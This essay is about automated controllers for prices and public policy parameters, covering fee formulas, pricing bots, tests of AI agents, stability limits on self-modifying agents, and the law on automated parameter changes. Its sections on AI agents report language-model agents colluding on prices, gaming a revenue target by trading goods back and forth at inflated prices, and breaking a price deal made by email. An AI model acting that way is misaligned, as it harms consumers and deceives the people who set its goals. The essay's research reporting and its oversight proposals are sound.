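Ethereum is a public computer network that records transactions in blocks, one about every 12 seconds. Since August 2021, each user has had to pay at least a base fee, which a formula recalculates after every block. Nobody approves the changes. If $b_t$ is the current fee, $g_t$ the amount of computation in the latest block and $g^*$ the target amount, the next fee is

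$$b_{t+1} = b_t\left(1+\frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{g_t-g^*}{g^*}\right)$$

A block can hold at most twice the target, so the fee can rise or fall by at most 12.5 per cent per block. But increases compound, so six full blocks in a row double the fee in just over a minute, and 20 raise it more than tenfold in four minutes.

Suppose that near the target, a 1 per cent higher fee reduces use by $\varepsilon$ per cent. The correction strength is then $\varepsilon/8$. With up-to-date data, the fee settles if the correction strength is below 2, which means $\varepsilon$ must be below 16. Demand rarely reaches that limit when users value their transactions very differently, but it can when many of them have the same maximum price.

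In an extreme case, every user will pay at most 100. At a fee of 95, the block is full, so the fee rises to 106.9. The next block is empty, so the fee falls to 93.5, then goes to 105.2, 92.1, 103.6 and 90.6. The fee never settles because every block is either full or empty.

Average block size still stays close to the target. A full block multiplies the fee by 1.125 and an empty one by 0.875. If every block is either full or empty, about 53 per cent must be full for the fee to stay in the same range over time, which puts average block size about 6 per cent above the target. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues proved a similar result for more general demand in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (2022). The fee can keep oscillating or even become chaotic, where tiny differences at the start lead to completely different paths, but average block size stays between the target and about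 6 per cent above it. In Ethereum's records, they found averages 2 to 3 per cent above the target.

That is good performance for the network's operators, because their computers have to handle the average load. A user who can wait a few minutes may not mind either. An income limit that swung in the same way would be much harder to live with, even if it met its annual budget. Whether an average is good enough depends on whether the people affected can wait for a better moment.

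### Two sellers and a 23-million-dollar book

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fruit flies. He followed the prices and worked out the rules. Once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's. The second then set its own at about 1.2706 times the first's. Together, the two steps multiply the price by

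$$0.9983\times1.2706\approx1.268$$

Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At that rate, a 100-dollar book would pass a million dollars in 39 rounds. The higher price peaked at about 23.7 million dollars on 18 April. Someone then apparently noticed, and the first seller's price fell to 106.23 dollars.

Each rule makes sense on its own. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that the second didn't own the book and planned to buy it from the first if a customer ordered it, and so had to charge more than the first. Neither rule used the book's cost or what anyone would pay for it, and the lack of sales had no effect on either price.

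Prices rose because the product of the two sellers' multipliers was greater than one, which neither seller could find by testing its own rule. Delay and overshooting played no part. Public bodies could create a similar spiral. If two neighbouring health authorities each set nurses' pay 2 per cent above the other's, pay rises by about 4 per cent in every round. An upper limit on either side's price or pay would stop the increase, and a check against actual sales or recruitment would reveal it sooner.

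### Prices that settle too high

Interacting controllers can also be stable and still do harm. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each had only the instruction to maximise its own profit, and the two could communicate only through their prices. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they settled on prices that typically brought in 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would make compared with normal competition.

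The programs had also learned to enforce those prices. When the experimenters made one of them cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This made undercutting unprofitable without any agreement. The result may not carry over to real markets, because the training period was long and real companies can't experiment for that long while costs and demand stay the same.

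The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This suggests that competition weakened, because better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations with no rivals. The researchers inferred which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, so they may have misclassified some.

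Language models don't need such training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2025), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although their instructions did not mention coordination. Small changes in the instructions' wording affected how high prices went, and the agents' written plans included concerns about starting a price war. The study used small simulated markets and an older model, so it doesn't show how much today's agents would raise prices in a real market.

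A stability test would not detect the problem in any of these markets, because the prices hardly move. Detecting it requires comparing prices with costs, or with prices in a similar market where sellers set them independently. A public authority that lets an agent negotiate fees with suppliers' agents would need to make the same comparison.

### Buyers can leave

A driver who dislikes a parking price can use a garage, take a bus or shop somewhere else. That limits the harm and gives the controller information, because the empty space appears in its data. Someone who needs unemployment benefit cannot apply to another government, and if they give up, their absence from the data is easy to misread.

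The effects of price changes also appear sooner. San Francisco could measure a response within weeks, though judging the whole scheme still took two years and a set of control areas. A school that hires a tutor in September may not know for years whether more of its pupils will graduate. By then, its funding could have changed several times, once a year, making it impossible to tell which change had an effect.

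Most pricing mistakes are easy to reverse. A city can restore last month's parking price overnight, and if a meter charges 25 cents an hour too much for eight weeks, someone who parks there for two hours every weekday loses 20 dollars. But a school can't easily bring back a teacher it dismissed in October, and restoring a benefit after two months does not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

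## Can an AI agent be a stable controller, and what limits does it need?

Most of the controllers that set parking prices, tolls and fees were fixed formulas. In *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026) compared a formula with a language model that chose the policy parameters itself. The formula performed better in their simulated care home, and they concluded that language models should assess situations while explicit rules control policy. The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than its scores suggest.

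### A simulated care home

The home has 30 residents, and each run lasts 200 days. Every resident has a loneliness score between 0 and 1, which falls when they have company. The three policy parameters are the intensity of social events, the probability that an eligible resident gets a visit, and the loneliness score above which a resident is eligible.

Every seven days, a language model rates how urgently each of the loneliest residents needs events and visits. If the average priority for visits is above 0.75, explicit rules raise the visit probability by 0.05, to a maximum of 0.5, and lower the eligibility threshold by 0.02, to a minimum of 0.4. A similar rule can increase the intensity of social events.

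Zhong and colleagues ran five conditions, each with four random starting networks. The scores are average loneliness on the last day.

| Condition | How the parameters were set | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| No support | No events or visits | 0.717 |
| Fixed settings | Visit probability 0.3 and threshold 0.6 throughout | 0.674 |
| Simple switch | The model's risk ratings switched events between two intensities | 0.680 |
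| Explicit rules | The model rated residents and formulas changed the parameters | 0.607 |
| Language model | The model chose any values within the bounds | 0.687 |

They attribute the result partly to the 0.05 step cap, which they say prevented instability. The language model had no such cap, and its settings went up and down.

### Rules that could only increase support

The explicit rules contained no downward step, so they could not oscillate. In every run they increased support until the parameters reached their bounds, by day 134 for the visit probability and day 176 for the threshold. The intensity of events never changed. The score did not penalise support, so the best policy was probably to give as much as possible from the first day. Zhong and colleagues did not run a fixed policy at that maximum, which might well have beaten the explicit rules because residents would have had the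 extra visits months earlier.

The step cap made no difference either. When Zhong and colleagues changed it to 0.03 or 0.08, the results were identical to three decimal places, probably because the cap affected only the rule for social events, which was never triggered.

The priority threshold mattered much more. In two test runs, raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 increased final loneliness from 0.636 to 0.680, about the same as under the fixed settings. Residents' extra visits therefore depended on whether the language model tended to rate them nearer 0.8 or 0.7. A new version of the model that rated the same residents slightly lower could reduce their support without anyone changing a rule.

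That check also raises doubts about the published figures. Its two runs under the standard rules ended at 0.623 and 0.648. For all four runs to average 0.607, the other two would have to average about 0.579. The standard deviation would then be at least 0.03 instead of the reported 0.02, so the figures can't all come from the same set of runs.

The experiment used Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024. With only four runs per condition, the model did not score significantly worse than the fixed settings, so the experiment doesn't show that letting a model adapt the parameters does harm.

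The design is more convincing than the performance claim. An auditor can trace every parameter change to a number and a formula, but no further back than the model's ratings, which nobody can recompute by hand. In the experiment, one small model moved settings back and forth without a measurable benefit. The experiment did not test whether explicit rules control policy better than a capable agent.

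### Learning controllers that did well

Controllers that learn have performed better in other simulations. *European sovereign debt control through reinforcement learning* (Khundadze and Semmler, 2025) modelled a euro area divided into North and South. The controller set the interest rate and each region's budget balance over 30 steps. Its targets were 2 per cent inflation, public debt of 60 per cent of annual output, and output at its normal level.

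The study compared reinforcement learning with model predictive control, which uses an explicit model to plan several moves ahead, makes the first move and then plans again. Reinforcement learning brought the South's debt close to the target and the North's below it. Model predictive control produced smoother paths but left the South's debt at about 70 per cent.

However, the comparison was uneven. Khundadze and Semmler say that both methods started from the same values, but they describe the South's debt as starting a little above 75 per cent in one run and above 110 per cent in the other, so the learning controller apparently had less debt to remove. Too much training also made the learning controller unstable in several simulations, so they stopped training after 200 practice runs.

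Both methods failed when the interest rate was higher than the economy's growth rate, which makes existing debt grow faster than output. Under the learning controller, debt ended at 125 per cent in the South and above 150 per cent in the North. Under model predictive control, the South's debt grew explosively.

*Optimal Control Meets Online Mechanism* applies a learning controller to a blockchain that issues new tokens. The controller sets the issuance rate, and token holders decide whether to stake (lock up tokens to support the network). The controller starts with a formula derived from a model of the holders' behaviour and refines it during use. It tracked its target significantly better than a fixed issuance rate or no action. Neither alternative responds to results, so a simple feedback formula would have been a harder test.

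These controllers had a model of the system or were trained in a simulation of it. Itkin's learning regulator was also trained in a simulation, but it only turned some runaway runs into milder cycles. A public body that lacks a realistic simulation of its claimants or building firms can't count on similar results.

### Tests of 2026 models

Llama 3 8B is a poor guide to the agents a government could use now. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. They set prices, advertising budgets and research spending. Costs often came immediately, while the effects on revenue and customer losses appeared weeks later.

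Claude Fable 5 finished its best run with $12.6 million and GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million, but one of Fable's three runs and two of Sol's ended in bankruptcy. Only one other model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished any run with more money than it started with. A simple rule that kept prices fixed and mainly adjusted computing capacity to recent use made $15.8 million.

The rule had an advantage because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of it in the simulator and reported the best one, while the agents had to learn about the market as they ran the company. Even so, the result shows that a well-chosen fixed price can beat frequent adjustment when effects are delayed and customers' preferences change. The bankruptcies also matter, because a government that lets an agent set an income limit can't run it three times and keep the best result.

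In *YC-Bench* (2026), He, Jain and colleagues found that only three of 12 models consistently ended a simulated year with more than their starting capital. Later models did better in a different test, *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which Fan, Shen and colleagues had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol increased its starting money about 14-fold on average, but four models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

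Fan and colleagues also checked whether the agents learned from experience, using 8,647 cases in which an agent reordered a product from an honest supplier it had used before. Only two of the 18 models showed clear signs of negotiating lower prices as the year went on. The model that learned the most was made by Alibaba, where most of the researchers work, though they have published their code. An agent that doesn't learn from repeated results could keep misjudging how strongly people respond to a parameter.

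Memory is a related weakness. In both the company and the shop tests, the surrounding software removed old material from the agent's working record, so the agent had to keep its own notes. If an agent forgets that it increased inspections last quarter and that the effect does not yet show in the data, it may increase them again. A separate program should therefore record every change until its effect appears.

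Capable agents can also exploit a badly chosen target. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee supply chain, some pairs of agents with a revenue target sold goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could record more revenue. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three models ran competing vending machines and coordinated prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

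### When an agent can change its own rule

A fixed formula can change a policy parameter but not the formula itself. An AI agent may also be able to change its estimates, its tools or its goal. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) distinguishes five levels of authority according to what the system may change while running. The examples here apply these levels to the labour inspectorate.

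| Level | What the system may change | At the inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in its own rule | It applies a fixed formula to the latest breach rate |
| 2 | Its internal estimates and settings | It re-estimates how firms respond to inspections |
| 3 | Which existing rule or tool it uses | It switches between a strict and a light formula |
| 4 | How its tools fit together | It adds a forecasting program before the formula |
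| 5 | Its goal or overall design | It replaces the breach rate with an injury rate |

A fully automatic system can still be at level 1. Above that level, the agent's changes to itself become part of the feedback loop, and a rule that was stable on its own may no longer be. Eslami and Yu proved that the error dies out if

$$r > a\,v + c\,w + h\,\Delta + \frac{\ln m}{s} + \frac{\ln n}{q}$$

Here $r$ is the rate at which a measure of the error would shrink with no delay and no changes to the agent's rule. The agent adapts its settings at a speed of up to $v$ and its design or goals at up to $w$, and $a$ and $c$ are the system's respective sensitivities to those changes. The total delay is at most $\Delta$, and $h$ is the penalty per unit of delay. A switch between rules can multiply the error measure by up to $m$, and switches are $s$ apart on average. In the last term, $n$ is the maximum multiplier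 for rearranging tools, and $q$ is the average time between rearrangements.

Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget because every kind of change reduces the same margin. Suppose the error measure would shrink at a rate of 0.5 a month without adaptation or delay. Adapting the settings lowers that rate by 0.1 and a two-month delay lowers it by 0.2, which leaves 0.2. If a switch between rules can double the error measure, switches must average at least $\ln 2/0.2 \approx 3.5$ months apart. A four-month delay would lower the rate by 0.4 and leave no margin, so the guarantee would fail however rarely the agent switches.

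The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that breaks it may still be stable. Its constants are hard to estimate, as Eslami and Yu acknowledge, especially for a language model. An inspectorate can't yet calculate its own budget this way, but it can use the trade-off. An agent that re-estimates its rule often should switch between rules less often, and all changes should be slower when delays are longer. If several agents control different parts of the system, none of them can check the condition alone.

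Switching can make two harmless rules harmful. Suppose the inspectorate's data are two quarters late and its correction strength is 0.6, just below the stability limit of 0.618. Used continuously, this rule produces swings that slowly die out. A second rule keeps the inspection rate constant, which leaves the error unchanged. If an agent uses the first rule for four quarters and the second for two, and then repeats the pattern, the breach rate runs:

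8, 6.2, 4.4, 2.6, 1.9, 1.9, 1.9, 3.8, 5.6, 7.5, 8.2

Each swing is 4 per cent larger than the last, because the agent stops correcting whenever the error is at its largest. Eslami and Yu report a similar failure in a simulation where a small language model wrote the switching rule. But the equations they print don't reproduce the failure. From the stated starting point, the system crosses the switching threshold once and then settles.

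A self-adjusting controller contributed to the fatal crash of an X-15, an American rocket plane, on 15 November 1967. The controller kept raising its own correction strength until it detected slight oscillation, then lowered it. During the flight, an electrical fault and the pilot's disorientation contributed to a spin at high altitude. The aircraft came out of the spin, but the controller began to oscillate and failed to reduce its correction strength as the air became denser. This failure prevented a recovery, and the aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

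Eslami and Yu suggest treating an agent as a source of proposals. A separate program with fixed rules accepts a proposal only if it respects limits on step size, timing and permitted values, and otherwise rejects or modifies it. The agent must not be able to edit that program. This works even if nobody can explain how the agent reached its proposal, but how well it works depends on the limits that people have approved.

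### How far to move when the effect is uncertain

A controller first has to decide how much of an error to correct. In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that uncertainty about a policy's effect is a reason to do less. Let $u$ be the size of the move and $T$ the change that the authority wants. Each unit of $u$ changes the result by $G$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The expected squared miss is

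$$(Gu-T)^2+\sigma^2u^2$$

It is smallest when

$$u=\frac{G\,T}{G^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $G=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the best move is $T/1.25$, or 80 per cent of the full move. At the inspectorate, suppose each extra point of inspection lowers the breach rate by half a point on average, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a point. To remove a three-point error, the full move would raise the inspection rate by six points, from 10 to 16 per cent. Brainard's rule would raise it by 4.8 points. This would leave the breach rate 0.6 points above the target on average, but the expected squared miss would be a fifth smaller than with the full move.

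Brainard's rule applies to a single decision and doesn't account for delay. Repeating an 80 per cent correction every quarter with data two quarters late would exceed the stability limit of 61.8 per cent. The rule also leaves out the value of learning, even though a larger move can reveal the true effect sooner.

### Limits on the size and timing of changes

The table shows the effect of applying one limit at a time to the unstable inspectorate loop, in which data are two quarters late and each adjustment removes two thirds of the observed error. The figures are breach rates in per cent, and the target is 5.

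| Limit | Start | Quarter 2 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 6 | Quarter 8 | Quarter 10 | Quarter 12 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 1.3 | 4 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 3.1 | Growing swings |
| Step cap | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | Permanent swings |
| Dead band | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | Permanent swings |
| Longer interval | 8 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Settles |
| Half the strength | 8 | 6 | 4.3 | 4 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.3 | Settles |

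The step cap limits changes in the inspection rate to half a point a quarter, which here moves the breach rate by half a point. The cap stops the swings from growing, but the breach rate still swings between 4.2 and 5.8 per cent. Halving the cap would halve the swings but double the time to reach the target, from six quarters to twelve. The swings would continue because the inspectorate would still react too strongly to old data.

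A step cap is still worth having. It limits the harm from one bad reading or software error, and gives households and firms time to adjust. SFpark's 25-cent step served as such a cap. But a cap also slows the response in an emergency, and it can make a badly designed loop look acceptable by keeping its permanent swings small enough to mistake for noise.

Smaller steps may help in more complicated systems. *ADAPT* (Manik and Wang, 2026) simulated a scientific journal that automatically adjusts its threshold for sending papers to review. During a period of unusual disagreement among reviewers, the smallest step left a backlog of 96 papers. Larger steps left between 185 and 229, with the threshold stuck at its upper bound.

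These results come from one random starting point per step size. In ten other runs with the default step, the backlog ended between 160 and 197, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. With the smallest step, more disputed papers also went to extra review. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, a common training method that restricts each update of the learned rule to prevent large, destabilising changes.

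The dead band in the table, which makes the controller ignore errors of up to 1.5 points, doesn't solve the delay problem either, and the breach rate swings between 2 and 8 per cent. A dead band is good at filtering out noise. Suppose the true breach rate is exactly 5 per cent and the inspectorate makes 250 random visits a quarter. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so a dead band of 1.4 points either side would still trigger a needless change in roughly a third of quarters. Doubling the width reduces that to about one in twenty. But if the true rate then rose to 7 per cent, the controller would respond in only about 30 per cent of quarters.

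An agent that chooses between rules can also use a dead band. The inspectorate might switch to a strict formula when the breach rate rises above 6 per cent and return to a light one only when it falls below 4 per cent. If the rate can't move by more than one point a quarter, switches are at least two quarters apart. Eslami and Yu proved a general version of this result. With a dead band, though, the agent may keep using the wrong formula while the rate is between the two thresholds.

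The longer interval works best in this example. The inspectorate adjusts every third quarter, so the effect of each change appears in its data before it makes the next one. The error falls from three points to one, then to a third of a point, with no overshoot. If delays vary, the interval has to allow for the longest plausible delay. A long interval can leave a new problem unaddressed for more than a year if the problem starts just after a measurement, so people need a way to intervene earlier.

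### Bounds on the parameter

Upper and lower bounds stop an agent from moving an income limit to zero or sending inspectors to every site each week. A parameter that stays at its bound is also a warning. The target may be out of reach, the bound may be too tight, or the rule may push in only one direction, as it did in the care home. In the simulated journal, the review threshold ended at its upper bound in all ten runs of the disagreement test with the default step, which left the controller with one fewer way to respond.

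In a controller that adds up past errors, a bound can also cause windup, as Congress's overrides did in Medicare's fee formula. Suppose a benefit overspends its budget by 2 million a month for a year while the income limit is already at its lower bound. The running total of errors reaches 24 million. If spending then falls to 2 million a month below budget, the total takes another year to return to zero, and the controller keeps the income limit at its lower bound throughout.

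Freezing the total at the bound would avoid that extra year, but the controller would never recover the overspending. Someone has to decide whether to accept the loss or recover it another way. Otherwise, windup protection can hide a persistent deficit.

### Trying a change in some places first

If the controller first changes a parameter in only some districts, chosen at random, the others serve as a comparison group. Suppose the inspectorate raises its inspection rate in 20 of 40 districts. The breach rate stays at 8 per cent there but rises from 8 to 9 per cent in the other 20, because a building boom has brought in inexperienced firms. The extra inspections prevented a one-point rise. Without the comparison, an agent would conclude that the extra inspections had no effect and might increase the inspection rate far more.

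The comparison also provides the average effect and the uncertainty used in Brainard's rule. The same method can test a new version of the agent's update rule as well as a new parameter value. The old rule keeps running in the other districts in case the test districts do worse.

Comparing districts with different settings takes time and treats people unequally. Two households with the same income might have different benefit limits because they live in different districts, which is harder to justify than different inspection rates. Firms may move work to lightly inspected districts, which would make the comparison misleading. With only a few districts, a real effect may also be too small to distinguish from chance.

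### Returning to a safe setting

If something goes wrong, software can restore the last setting known to be safe. This limits how long the failure lasts, and nobody has to find the cause first. The software should also restore the agent's rule, its stored estimates and any running total, or the agent may repeat the same moves when it restarts.

A setting counts as safe only if it stayed in force long enough for its effects to appear in the data. A controller that changes its settings every quarter, using data that arrives two quarters late, never holds a setting that long, so it may have no safe setting to return to. This is another reason to wait longer between changes.

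Conditions may also have changed since the old setting was last used. Returning an inspection rate from 16 to 10 per cent in one step could be more disruptive than leaving it at 16 while staff investigate. Restoring a benefit's old income limit doesn't repay the households that lost money in the meantime, so the authority needs a separate process to find them and pay them what they missed.

### Early-warning statistics

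Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach instability. One sign is a rise in lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the next. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on drones by cutting pieces off their propellers. They analysed 247 flights with 0, 10 or 15 per cent damage. The drones consistently lost control at about 30 per cent damage, and occasionally at 15 per cent in demanding conditions.

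The autocorrelation of rotor speeds rose with the damage, even when the drone seemed to fly normally. A reading from a drone with 10 per cent damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59 per cent of the time, and this rose to 76 per cent with 15 per cent damage. Chance would give 50 per cent, so a single reading is weak evidence. The method also needs readings from a healthy period for comparison, and it doesn't show how close the system is to failure or what is causing the problem, as van Beers and colleagues note.

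The method is much harder to use with policy data. A drone produces a long series of readings in one flight, but five years of quarterly breach rates provide only 20. An autocorrelation estimate from 20 readings has a standard error of about 0.2, so a real change could easily go unnoticed.

In some policy loops, autocorrelation falls as instability approaches. If the inspectorate's data are one quarter late and independent random shocks hit the breach rate every quarter, the lag-1 autocorrelation is $1/(1+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the correction strength. It falls from 0.80 at a strength of 0.25 to 0.53 at 0.9, close to the stability limit of 1. Monitoring only for a rise in autocorrelation would therefore miss the approaching instability. The variance of the breach rate gives a better warning because it grows about two and a half times over the same range.

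A recession or a change in how inspectors record breaches can also increase the variance. If every alarm stopped the agent, false alarms could leave a parameter frozen when it needed to change. It is better for an alarm to reduce the size of the changes the agent may make and alert someone who can find the cause.

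## What does the law require before a parameter changes?

Limits on an agent have legal force only if someone with the authority to set them has done so. Most law on automated decisions concerns individual cases and entitles a person to notice, reasons, human review or an appeal. A new income limit is closer to a general rule, and the law controls general rules mainly by regulating how they are made. An agency can therefore change an income limit unlawfully even if it fully explains its decision to every household it refuses.

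### A tax rise in Denver and a cut in food stamps

The US Supreme Court distinguished general changes from charges on particular people in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 per cent, and an owner wanted a hearing first. Seven years earlier, the court had required a hearing when Denver charged particular owners for paving their street. It did not require one this time because the change applied to everyone. It held that the owners were protected by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule".

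A later case, *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), concerned a cut in food stamp benefits. In 1981 Congress lowered the deduction that food stamp households could take from their earnings from 20 to 18 per cent. A household earning 1,000 dollars a month then had 20 dollars more countable income and lost about 6 dollars a month in benefits. Households in Massachusetts complained that the state's notice didn't tell them how much they would lose. The Supreme Court ruled that the legislative process had given them all the procedure the Constitution required. Households could still ask for a hearing if the state had miscalculated their benefit, but not to challenge the 18 per cent rate.

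### When a new number needs public comment

Voters don't elect the agencies that set policy parameters, so Congress gave the public another way to influence them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments, and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Act exempts rules about benefits, grants and loans. The federal health department waived that exemption in 1971 but reclaimed it in early 2025, so it can now change some benefit parameters without inviting comments unless another statute requires them.

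Medicare law requires public notice and comment before some payment changes. Medicare pays extra to hospitals that treat many poor patients, using a formula that depends partly on which patients count. In 2014 the government kept the same formula but posted a spreadsheet online that included an additional group of patients, which lowered the hospitals' payments. In *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this change needed public notice and comment.

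A formula fixed in advance, however, leaves nothing to comment on. Social Security pensions, for example, rise each year with a price index named in the law. The agency calculates and announces the increase, and anyone with the index could work out the same figure.

If a published rule fixes the target, the data and the formula an AI agent uses, each new value resembles the pension increase. If the agent uses its own judgement, or retrains the model that produces the value, outsiders can't calculate the result and the agency seems to be making a new choice each time. The Supreme Court has not ruled on a number set by a learning system.

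Public comment periods commonly last 30 to 60 days, so requiring one for every adjustment would defeat the purpose of monthly updates. The added delay would also reduce how strongly the agent could safely correct errors. It would be more practical to invite comments on the update rule, the bounds and the step cap, and let the agent work within them.

### Idaho's unexplained budgets

Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, can apply to a parameter even when nobody can explain or justify its effect on individuals. Idaho gave adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the software that calculated it. Every budget started from a figure called the constant, which was $24,476.75 for one woman. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87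 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a total.

In July 2011 Idaho changed the constant, the variables and their weights, and many participants' budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount without explaining the reduction, according to Midpage's case summary (2015). Courthouse News Service reported that the participants alleged the benchmark budget had dropped from $54,965 to $24,476. The participants needed an explanation because the weights had changed too, so that drop alone doesn't show how much any person lost.

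In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the notices had to give reasons. In its decision a year later, the district court also examined the tool itself. Idaho had started with records from 3,512 participants, but its statistical software could use only 733. One discarded record showed a budget of 24 million dollars. The department knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not. It had also never checked how many people received too little, although its own staff estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to 10 or 15 per cent of participants.

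Staff raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reviewed by hand. This isn't an error rate for all budgets, because people with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to ask for a review. Idaho later abolished these reviews, and the officers who heard appeals against care plans had no power to change a budget.

The court ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated due process. It ordered the department to plan improvements and regular tests. In the Massachusetts case, Congress had openly chosen a number whose effect everyone could see, whereas Idaho's formula produced budgets that the department could neither explain nor show to be adequate. The ruling also counts against leaving parameters unchanged, since part of the fault was that Idaho had never recalculated them.

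However, a court order doesn't supply a better formula. The parties settled in 2016, but the ACLU of Idaho says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state still has no fair replacement and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. The ACLU represents the participants, so this is one side's account.

### Arkansas and the emergency rule

In the Arkansas dispute over the home-care algorithm that nobody on the state's staff could explain, the central legal issue was how the state had adopted its rule. The claimants alleged that the switch from nurses' assessments to the algorithm had cut their care hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them.

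On 14 May 2018 a judge barred the algorithm until the department had adopted it properly, because the public notice had been inadequate. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that the department proposed an emergency rule and that a committee of legislators approved it the same week. The judge then found the department in contempt of court.

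The state's Supreme Court overturned that finding in 2019. Two dissenting justices objected that the department had given no evidence to justify an emergency, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. So notice requirements can stop a parameter change the public had no chance to discuss, but they protect people poorly if an agency can call its own mistake an emergency.

### Federal rules for high-impact AI

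The US government has further rules for its own agencies in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* explains that the memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects. Agencies have to monitor such systems, ensure adequate human oversight and offer affected people a remedy or appeal. They must pause or stop a system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, though they can grant waivers if they report them publicly.

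An agent that sets a federal income limit would plausibly qualify, because the definition covers actions as well as decisions. The duty to monitor would then be more useful than the right to appeal, because a household refused under the new limit would have no error in its own case to correct.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this memo and its predecessor under President Biden to the same decade of advocacy. The approach has therefore survived a change of administration. But a later memo could replace the current one without a vote in Congress, and the current one doesn't bind the states, which run much of the American benefit system.

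### Is an income limit "high-risk" in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One category covers systems that evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits, or that grant or deny them. The European Commission's examples include software that recommends whether someone should get unemployment benefit, even if an official decides, and software that distributes scarce home-care hours among eligible people.

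An agent that only sets the income limit does not assess individuals. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) make two comparisons that suggest different answers about whether such an agent is high-risk. AI that helps to design life insurance products is outside the high-risk category for insurance because it assesses no individual, even though it may set the framework for prices. In recruitment, however, software that chooses the necessary qualifications for a job is high-risk, while software that writes a job description from qualifications set by a recruiter is exempt.

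An income limit resembles a job qualification because it determines who can succeed before anyone applies. But the wording of the benefits category better supports the insurance comparison, because it refers to evaluating the eligibility of natural persons. An agency that wants certainty should assume that its agent is high-risk, particularly if the same system also processes applications. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

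The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula at all. Nevada's graduation score comes from a trained model, but the education category concerns admission and the assignment of pupils to schools, so a score used only to distribute money might not be covered either.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

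The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They don't have to approve each output in advance, so an agent could change a parameter every month as long as somebody can monitor and stop it. If the parameter were the income limit for a benefit, the agency would have to decide beforehand which limit counts as the safe state.

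A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, however, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation.

This exception concerns changes to the AI system. A new income limit is the system's output, so an agent that applies an unchanged formula can change the limit every month without modifying itself. The exception matters when the agent retrains its estimate of how people respond or alters its formula. For benefit systems, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. An authority that builds its own agent could therefore define the permitted changes and then approve them.

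An agent may be hard to classify because its intended purpose is less clear than ordinary software's, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out. An agent bought to forecast benefit spending might later gain the power to refuse claims, which would move it into the high-risk class.

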